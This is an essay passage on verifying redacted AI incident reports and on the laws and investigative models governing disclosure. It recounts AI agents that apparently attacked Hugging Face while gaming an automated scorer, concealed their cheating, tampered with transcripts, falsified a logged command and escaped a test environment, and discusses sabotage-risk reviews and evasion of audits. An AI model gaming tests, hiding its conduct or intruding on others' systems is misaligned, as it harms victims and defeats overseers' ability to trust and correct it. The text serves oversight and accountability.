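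The pattern has continued in more prominent trials. Balaban, Mohyuddin and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols (RAPTURE)*, examined 268 protocols of late-stage trials published in leading medical journals. The share with redactions rose from zero in 2010 to 60.8% in 2021, and most of the redactions were in the statistical design. The paper is partly a joke. It predicts that protocols will be entirely redacted between 2073 and 2136, and the researchers blacked out parts of their own text. Their redactions show that removing a single word can reverse a conclusion if the gap isn't marked. In an online copy of the abstract that has lost its black bars, one sentence reads "A legitimate rationale for the redactions could be found". The researchers almost certainly wrote the opposite, since they go on to call for a strategy against redactions.

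A reader of an AI incident report can list the parts that would reveal a serious failure, such as what the company knew beforehand or how it trained the model, and check whether redactions are concentrated there. In the METR–Redwood report, the marked redactions concern training, quantities, resets and the names of other organisations. Of these, only the training details clearly belong on the reader's list. But decisions by OpenAI's staff were out of scope, so the absence of redactions on that subject is not reassuring.

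Drug trials also provide some evidence on how often researchers wrongly imply that a company had no control over their work. Kasenda and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, compared 647 protocols for industry-backed trials with the articles that followed. Ethics committees in three countries had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. In 86% of the protocols, the company had a right to review the article or block it. Most of the published articles did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases the article suggested that the company had placed no constraints on the researchers, but in 18 of those the protocol showed that it had.

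So the chance that a company had such a right was 86% across all the protocols and still 72% when the authors implied that it had none. The odds fell from about 6 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, which means the authors' assurance divided them by about 2.4. In the invented example, the statement from dependent investigators divided the odds by about 1.9, and the one from independent investigators divided them by 9.5. The real assurances were therefore only slightly stronger evidence than the dependent investigators' statement. This calculation is rough because 25 cases is a small sample and the two percentages come from different sets of trials.

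A company can also have a right to remove text without using it. Some of the authors may have had complete freedom in practice and seen no reason to mention a clause that the company never invoked. Wijk and colleagues did disclose OpenAI's power over their text, in the introduction. The trial results don't show that their redaction statement is false, but the results are a reason to give little weight to any report whose authors call themselves independent without disclosing the terms.

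## How findings can be checked without publishing the evidence

Drug trials suggest that authors' assurances about their own independence are weak evidence, so readers of a redacted report have good reason to want its findings checked by someone other than the authors. Several methods allow this while keeping the evidence confidential.

### A second reader of the unredacted text

A company can show an outside reviewer both the full and redacted versions of a report and let the reviewer comment publicly on the redactions. Anthropic did this in August 2025 with its report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR about the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's stated reasons justified them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether any were relevant to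 METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) approved the redactions but identified one that mattered, the removal of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended a summary, and the final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Readers could then see which step of the argument depended on an undisclosed number. But METR could not verify the estimate, so it too was relying on Anthropic on this point.

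METR made its most valuable discovery by asking questions, because comparing the two versions of a report cannot reveal an error that appears in both. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its chain of thought look harmless. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one before it published.

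The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), appeared in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and gave a reason for each in a footnote. METR noted that one of the four passages removed to protect intellectual property contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published other information that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence.

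That limit mattered much more in May 2026, when METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on the risks of automated research. The section contained no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) did not assess whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. A company that summarises its evidence from the start has nothing to redact, so a second reader who comments only on redactions will miss the largest gaps.

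Because METR had access to the survey, it found two problems that the published summary could not have revealed. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The survey's lowest option was also "<50%", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

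In an incident investigation, the second reader should not be one of the investigators, because they have already negotiated the redactions. For the Hugging Face incident, this person could compare the investigators' private report with the public one and say whether the statement summarizing the redactions is fair. The second reader would also need better terms than METR had, since Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in March and May. In March, METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

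### Records the company does not control

The victim of an incident often has its own records, which can confirm a finding without anyone disclosing more of the company's evidence. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that the attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access that day. In the transcripts, agents notice that their stolen credentials have stopped working, and one of them posts about it on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite both sources, so readers have good reason to accept the date even though they cannot see most of the transcripts.

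A match of this kind is convincing only if the two accounts are independent. Hugging Face's first disclosure meets this condition because OpenAI did not yet know about its own role. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that role four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked.

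Hugging Face's longer timeline of late July is less independent, because OpenAI contributed to it. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the timeline dates the first root-level command on an outside server to 04:01 UTC on 9 July and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Both dates fit the METR–Redwood report. But Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the Hugging Face and OpenAI timelines, so agreement on those details does not corroborate the report.

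A victim's records are also much better evidence of what happened than of why. Fortune presented the Hugging Face post-mortem as proof that the agents were looking for answers to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An agent with either motive might have copied the same files. But Hugging Face could probably help settle whether an agent posted two working credentials or 14, because it knows which ones it revoked.

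Suppliers' records can also help. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, listed eight security flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for a new version. JFrog had little reason to announce flaws that its product didn't have, so the notes are good evidence that the flaws existed, but they don't show which ones the agents used.

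### Repeating the analysis in a secure room

A second team could analyse the same transcripts on monitored computers at the company's premises and take away only counts and error rates. Companies negotiating a merger already make similar arrangements, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They use "clean rooms", which are isolated physical or digital spaces for studying sensitive files, and "clean teams", whose members stay out of decisions in which the information would give them a conflict of interest.

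The second team would learn most by choosing its own methods. Rerunning the first team's software could catch a programming mistake, but it would repeat any poor definition. A new count of the agents that showed interest in tampering with their transcripts would help readers choose between the published estimates of 20% and 50%. The count could use a random sample instead of every transcript. If the second team examined 100 transcripts at random and found such interest in 50, the true share would probably be between 40% and 60%, which would rule out 20% under that team's definition.

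For the Hugging Face incident, the second team should also use a different AI system, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the first analysis and would probably repeat its mistakes. Inside the room, the team could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so OpenAI would not have to send its transcripts to a rival.

Even if both teams agreed, readers would have to trust that OpenAI had given them genuine and complete transcripts and had not interfered with their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried out software called PySyft for this purpose, running it on chips with secure enclaves, which shield data and code from the rest of the machine. By January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

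### Depositing the full report

Investigators could also give the unredacted report to a regulator or an independent trustee, who would publish it on an agreed date. The company would have to consent in advance, because otherwise the release might breach its confidentiality agreement. Each passage could have its own release date. A description of a security flaw might be published once the flaw is fixed, and details of training after two years, while the names of private individuals could stay redacted permanently.

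Because of the deposit, investigators know their redaction statement will be tested, so even those who depend on the company's goodwill would have a strong reason not to publish a false one. Readers could therefore give the statement more weight, even though they learn nothing new about the incident on the day of the deposit.

The arrangement depends on a trustee who will act when the company objects. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the report came out. A regulator would be harder for the company to influence, but its power to receive and publish such material depends on the law. Companies that fear lawsuits may refuse any deposit, because it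 preserves a candid document that plaintiffs could demand. A release in two years also does not help a customer who has to decide now whether to use the model.

### Committing to a text with a hash

A cryptographic commitment can let readers who receive the full report years later check whether someone has changed it. The investigators apply a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, to the full report and publish the string with the redacted version. When they release the full text, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string.

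Suppose the investigators redact an agent's budget of 40 million tokens. A toy version of the method works like this:

1. They choose a random value, 8,317, and write it after the 40 to make 408,317.
2. They divide by 10,007 and publish the remainder, 8,037.
3. Later they reveal both the 40 and the 8,317. Readers repeat the division and get 8,037 again.

If someone had changed the 40 to 30, dividing 308,317 would leave 8,107 and the change would be obvious. But this toy example is easy to cheat, because someone could claim that the random value had been 8,247 and present 308,247, which also leaves 8,037. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to prevent this. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. For a commitment that must last many years, investigators could publish the results of two differently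 designed hash functions in case someone breaks one of them.

The random value keeps readers from guessing the secret. Without it, if the missing figure were a whole number of millions from 1 to 1,000, a computer could try each candidate in the redacted sentence and find the matching hash almost instantly. A long random value makes this search infeasible. Investigators could also commit to each redacted passage separately, with its own random value, so that the company could later release one passage without exposing the rest.

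A matching hash proves that the text has not changed since the investigators published the hash. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because anyone can publish the hash of a false report. It also doesn't force anyone to reveal the text, so investigators should also deposit the report and the random values with a trustee. The company then cannot prevent the check by refusing to cooperate.

Commitments may be even more useful for the evidence than for the report. If a company published a hash of its logs every hour, investigators could later check that nobody had edited the logs after an incident. Investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted. Hashes would not have revealed a record that an agent had falsified before the company stored it.

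### Proving which model wrote a transcript

Readers usually have to trust the company about which model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model to check OpenAI's labels.

Investigators could use a statistical signature to test whether a particular model wrote a transcript. They would give the model the transcript and measure the probability it assigns to each successive word. These probabilities should generally be higher for the model's own writing than for another model's. Brundage and colleagues propose signatures for a related purpose, confirming that the model auditors examined is the one customers use. The test is weaker for distinguishing two versions of the same model, which may write almost identically. The test may still be possible in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says it encrypted the research model and does not say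 that it deleted the model.

Stronger methods require preparation. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of the software and model it has loaded, so readers have to trust the chip's maker but not the AI company. A cryptographic proof can go further. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then proves, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given output. Such proofs still take far more computing power than running the model, so they are impractical for transcripts of millions of tokens. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that detailed cryptographic records of how companies train and use their models might be ready in early 2027, if serious investment began soon.

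Even a perfect proof would establish only what the model wrote. It would not have exposed the "SPOOFTEST" falsification, because the model did write the recorded command.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for describing how thoroughly outsiders have checked an AI company. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026:

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Cost | Feasible |
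|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; tests of one system and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
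| 3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A high level means the auditors can be confident in their conclusion, even if they conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

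The upper levels are meant to deal with companies that cheat. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to question how much auditing the contributors recommend, but it does not make the distinction between checking a company's statements and relying on them less useful.

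The levels do not fit incident investigations very well. Wijk and colleagues read raw transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, which resembles the second level, but they spent six days, less than even the first level usually takes. A single grade would also hide differences in the evidence for each finding. Two sets of records support the end date of the attack, whereas only OpenAI's statement supports the reason for the investigation's start date. Investigators could help readers more by stating, for each main finding, who supplied the evidence and who else had checked it.

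### Does every extra reader make a leak more likely?

Companies can object that each person who sees a secret may leak it, deliberately or by accident. If every outside reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three readers and nearly 10% with ten. Thieves also want such secrets, and Brundage and colleagues report that they have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

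Those thefts also show that secrets are at risk even when no outsiders can read them. If hundreds of employees can already open a file, adding three monitored investigators may increase the risk only slightly. Companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections for AI audits like those used in such cases, including company-issued devices, work on the premises, liability for breaches and professional penalties. They would also split the evidence among auditors so that one leak could not expose all of it.

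When evidence is divided, an auditor who sees only part of it may miss a connection. The division can also be hard to maintain. During the 2025 review, Anthropic at first shared its draft with a small team at METR, but METR later obtained permission to discuss the draft with the rest of its core staff.

The objection has little force against publishing a hash or comparing a report with the victim's records, because neither requires new readers of the company's secrets. It is stronger against secure rooms, and stronger still against a trustee who holds the full reports of several AI companies and would be an obvious target for thieves. The trustee could reduce this risk by encrypting each report and splitting the key into three parts, any two of which would decrypt the report. The company, the trustee and a court could hold one part each. A thief who robbed only the trustee could not read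 the reports, and the company could not block a release that the trustee and the court both supported.

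## What laws and public investigators require

No law requires an AI company to deposit an unredacted report, commit to it with a hash or show it to a second reader. After a serious incident, the main legal duty is to notify a public authority, usually in confidence. California, New York and the European Union also have rules on what a company may cut from certain published documents. The company writes those documents itself, so the rules don't cover a report by invited outsiders.

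### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

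The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face fits none of them. Two of the four, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

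The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. This might cover the Hugging Face case, since ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether a scorer is one of the developer's controls. The attack, by about 700 agents on another company, may therefore not have been reportable.

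When an incident qualifies, the state's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Few companies train models on this scale, so a summary that conceals their identities can't include much detail about any one incident.

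SB 53's redaction rule is in a separate section, which covers the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

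These terms are much stricter than the ones OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues, which let OpenAI remove anything non-public. If SB 53's rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to explain why protecting a trade secret required a limit of thirty quotations. The rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that section of the law, and both OpenAI's post-mortem and the outsiders' report were voluntary.

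Another, broader provision prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by misrepresenting outsiders' findings in its own announcement, although the outsiders' report itself is not the developer's statement.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Invited investigators are not employees, so they probably can't rely on this. Federal trade secret law gives narrower protection to anyone who reveals a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An investigator could therefore take some redacted evidence to a prosecutor but could not publish it.

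### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that the legislature passed in 2026. A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

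Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours can start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to gain time by postponing its conclusion. If a rule like this had covered the Hugging Face case, regulators could have asked whether OpenAI already knew enough to believe this after the alert of 27 June.

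New York's redaction rule closely follows California's. Both apply to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, and both require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and the first anonymised annual report is due in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

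New York's RAISE Act does not require third-party audits, though earlier drafts would have, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers only have to summarise the role that third parties played in their risk assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Readers will learn from the summary that outsiders took part, but the company decides how to describe what those outsiders found.

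### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The intrusion at Hugging Face would most naturally count as serious harm to property, if the data theft and the cost of repairs are serious enough.

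The EU's Code of Practice for these models is clearer. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It requires an initial report within five days on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Later reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed, and the final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. These reports are much closer to a real investigation than California's short statement, but only the authorities receive them.

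Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Investigators invited by a company are not applying the Act, so their duty of confidence comes from their contract. If the Commission hired the same people to evaluate a model, which Article 92 allows, Article 78 would bind them too.

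The Code also asks companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where the public needs these to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove "sensitive commercial information", a looser category than the trade secrets that California protects. They do not have to summarise incident reports.

| Law | Who receives the incident report | Deadline | What the public receives | Documents the redaction rule covers |
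|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The company's safety framework and transparency reports |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An anonymised annual report from 2028 | The company's own compliance documents |
| AI Act and Code | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No incident report | The company's published summaries |

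OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July. If each rule applied and its deadline ran from that day, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates, so faster notification would have added little to public knowledge of the incident. The public mostly lacks evidence about the incident's causes, and none of these laws requires a company to publish that evidence.

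### The air crash model

Critics of OpenAI's terms often cite the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed it as a model in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams summarises in *'Urgency Is Real'*.

Federal law lets the NTSB enter an accident site, inspect records, test parts and subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and records. A similar duty to preserve evidence would help after AI incidents, but such a duty starts only when someone recognises that an accident has happened. It might not have saved the agents' messages lost on 6 July, when OpenAI thought it was only repairing a software flaw.

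The NTSB cannot employ experts on every aircraft, so it admits the companies involved as "parties" to the investigation. The manufacturer and the airline send engineers, who work in groups under NTSB investigators. The companies may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Parties help establish the facts and can submit their own proposed conclusions, but they do not take part in the NTSB's analysis. The agency's board members vote on the final report and the probable cause.

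Parties also must not release information about the investigation without permission. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists non-public details about a door plug that had blown out of one of its aircraft. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the agency had gathered and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing. Wijk and colleagues had no comparable power over what OpenAI published about the incident.

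A well-known weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer that may face lawsuits has an interest in what the investigation finds. In a 2000 study commissioned by the NTSB, the research organisation RAND warned about this conflict and recommended that the agency draw more on independent experts. The same problem would arise with AI, since the developer's staff usually understand a model best.

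The NTSB may publish a company's trade secrets in a report to protect health and safety, even if the company objects. It must first tell the company and let it comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. In July, by contrast, the investigators could object to a redaction, but OpenAI made the final decision.

The rules for cockpit recordings are a useful precedent for chains of thought. The law forbids the NTSB to release the audio, mainly to protect the crew's privacy, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A similar rule for AI incidents could keep complete chains of thought private while letting investigators quote every passage they need.

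Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident. This protects the agency from becoming an expert witness for either side and gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions. However, courts can admit the factual reports of the NTSB's investigators, which the agency's regulations distinguish from the board's report. The company's records also remain open to discovery.

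A company and outside investigators could copy some of these features in a contract:

| Feature of the NTSB | Could a voluntary agreement copy it? |
|---|---|
| Power to start an investigation and compel evidence | No; the company has to agree first |
| Duty to preserve evidence | Yes, if the parties sign before the incident |
| Company engineers assist, but outsiders lead | Yes |
| No company lawyers in the investigation | Yes |
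| Company comments on secrets, but someone else decides | Yes; the parties could appoint an arbitrator |
| Investigators control the final text | Yes, if the company gives up its redaction right |
| Conclusions barred from damages lawsuits | No; a contract cannot bind victims or courts |
| Public funding | No |

OpenAI could therefore have given independent investigators most of the control over publication that the NTSB has, without any new law. But only a statute can give investigators the power to investigate a company that refuses.

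### Alabama's subpoena

On 24 August 2026, two days before the METR–Redwood report appeared, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general had already demanded that the company preserve its records. Their letter, dated 4 August and published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), described how an agent had escaped its test environment through a software vulnerability.

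The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) covers many of the subjects that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded. It makes 16 requests, including ones for a description of OpenAI's safety measures, all materials on the unreleased model, and records of any other break-ins by its agents. It defines the incident to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models during July, even after the 13th.

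OpenAI must also produce every document it holds about the incident, whoever wrote it, and all earlier versions. On a literal reading, this includes the drafts and private report that Wijk and colleagues sent to OpenAI, and OpenAI's feedback. Alabama's lawyers could then see what OpenAI removed or asked to change.

The subpoena allows redactions only for legal privilege, not to protect intellectual property. For each redaction, OpenAI must identify the document's type, date, author and recipients, and explain its claim of privilege. Investigators could ask for a similar log of redactions in a voluntary agreement, even if they published only a summary of the log.

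Handing documents to an attorney general does not make them public. The subpoena does not ask OpenAI to let the state run the model, and Alabama would need technical experts to interpret the transcripts. The subpoena rests on a single consumer protection statute, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* explains. OpenAI could dispute how far that statute applies to internal testing.

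Alabama has requested the names of all employees who raised concerns about the safety or security of any model testing. Those employees may be the best witnesses, but staff who expect their names to reach a prosecutor may be slower to put concerns in writing. An investigator could ask for the concerns first, and for names only where necessary.

### Congress and the courts

Congress relied mostly on letters. House Democrats sent one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic in August, with 51 signatures between them, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 9 September, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation and asked Altman to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks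 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

A letter cannot compel an answer. Altman also declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators instead heard from outsiders, including METR's Chris Painter, who told them that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and that the attack was "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious goal. He also called for more public disclosure about incidents and the capabilities of advanced models (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

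Painter's testimony brought the findings to lawmakers but could not supply the missing evidence. Liu reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, whereas Wijk and colleagues wrote of at least tens of thousands of runs. The two figures may measure different things, but readers can't check because OpenAI removed the exact number. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised a larger problem, which is that policymakers don't know how many incidents companies never report.

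A lawsuit might reveal more information. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the suit goes ahead, the group could seek internal records through discovery, although a court can keep sensitive records confidential.

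### The European Commission's inquiries

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than sending letters in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and fine a provider that refuses.

Whether the Commission can use those powers here depends partly on Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. OpenAI could rely on this exclusion for its unreleased research model. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because that model was already on sale when it took part in the attack. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the attack, so a fine for OpenAI's conduct in July could face a legal challenge.

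Even a successful investigation might not give the public much more evidence, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish an account of an incident, and Article 78 limits what officials can reveal.

### Should independent investigation be compulsory?

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with outside experts such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. To protect companies, they propose that investigations begin only after clearly defined triggers and cover only the incident, that the law protect certain confidential information, and that one agency take priority to avoid duplicate inquiries.

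Other proposals would make outside scrutiny routine. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress to examine whether independent oversight needs a stronger legal basis. Audits can find weak safeguards before an incident, but someone still needs the power to reconstruct what happened if one occurs.

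The most serious objection to compulsion is that people may become less candid. In a compulsory investigation, the OpenAI researcher who mentioned training agents to collaborate might have been advised by a lawyer to answer only the question asked. The interviews by Woods and colleagues show that companies go to great lengths to avoid putting findings in writing when they fear a lawsuit. That fear could grow if Congress adopts the strict liability that Hawley favours, under which a developer would pay for damage even if it had taken reasonable care.

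This objection is weaker for AI incidents than for ordinary data breaches, because much of the evidence is transcripts written by the agents, which don't write more guardedly when a lawyer is involved. Candour matters more when investigators need to learn why staff ignored an alert or chose a training method. A company could still store fewer transcripts or delete them sooner, so a law would need to require companies to retain them even before an incident occurs.

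Legal access to records also helps only while people can understand them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that humans could not fully interpret.

Companies also have good reason to worry about their secrets. A government agency that held several developers' training methods would attract spies, and its officials might not recognise which details could help a rival. The NTSB's procedure reduces the risk of careless publication but not of theft. An agency could reduce the risk of theft by studying the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did.

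NTSB investigations often take one to two years. If an AI investigation took that long, the developer might replace the model before the findings were published. But the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, which gives the basic facts without a finding on the cause. An AI investigator could do the same and warn other developers who used the same kind of test early.

At the Senate hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed its AI development. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let agents operate unchecked. This dispute concerns limits on development more than investigations. An inquiry might occupy some researchers and keep a model out of use for a while, but OpenAI had already locked its research model away without being ordered to.

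How much a new law achieved would probably depend on which incidents triggered it. A definition like California's, which depends largely on deaths or enormous losses, could miss the Hugging Face attack. One that covered every faked test result would overwhelm the agency, since METR alone had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour. Congress could require companies to file brief reports of near misses and let the agency choose which ones to investigate.

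An agency could also hire METR or Redwood Research to do the technical work. The investigators' access and right to publish would then come from the agency, so they would have less reason to soften a report in the hope of another invitation. The agency would still have to consider METR's other ties to AI companies before hiring it.
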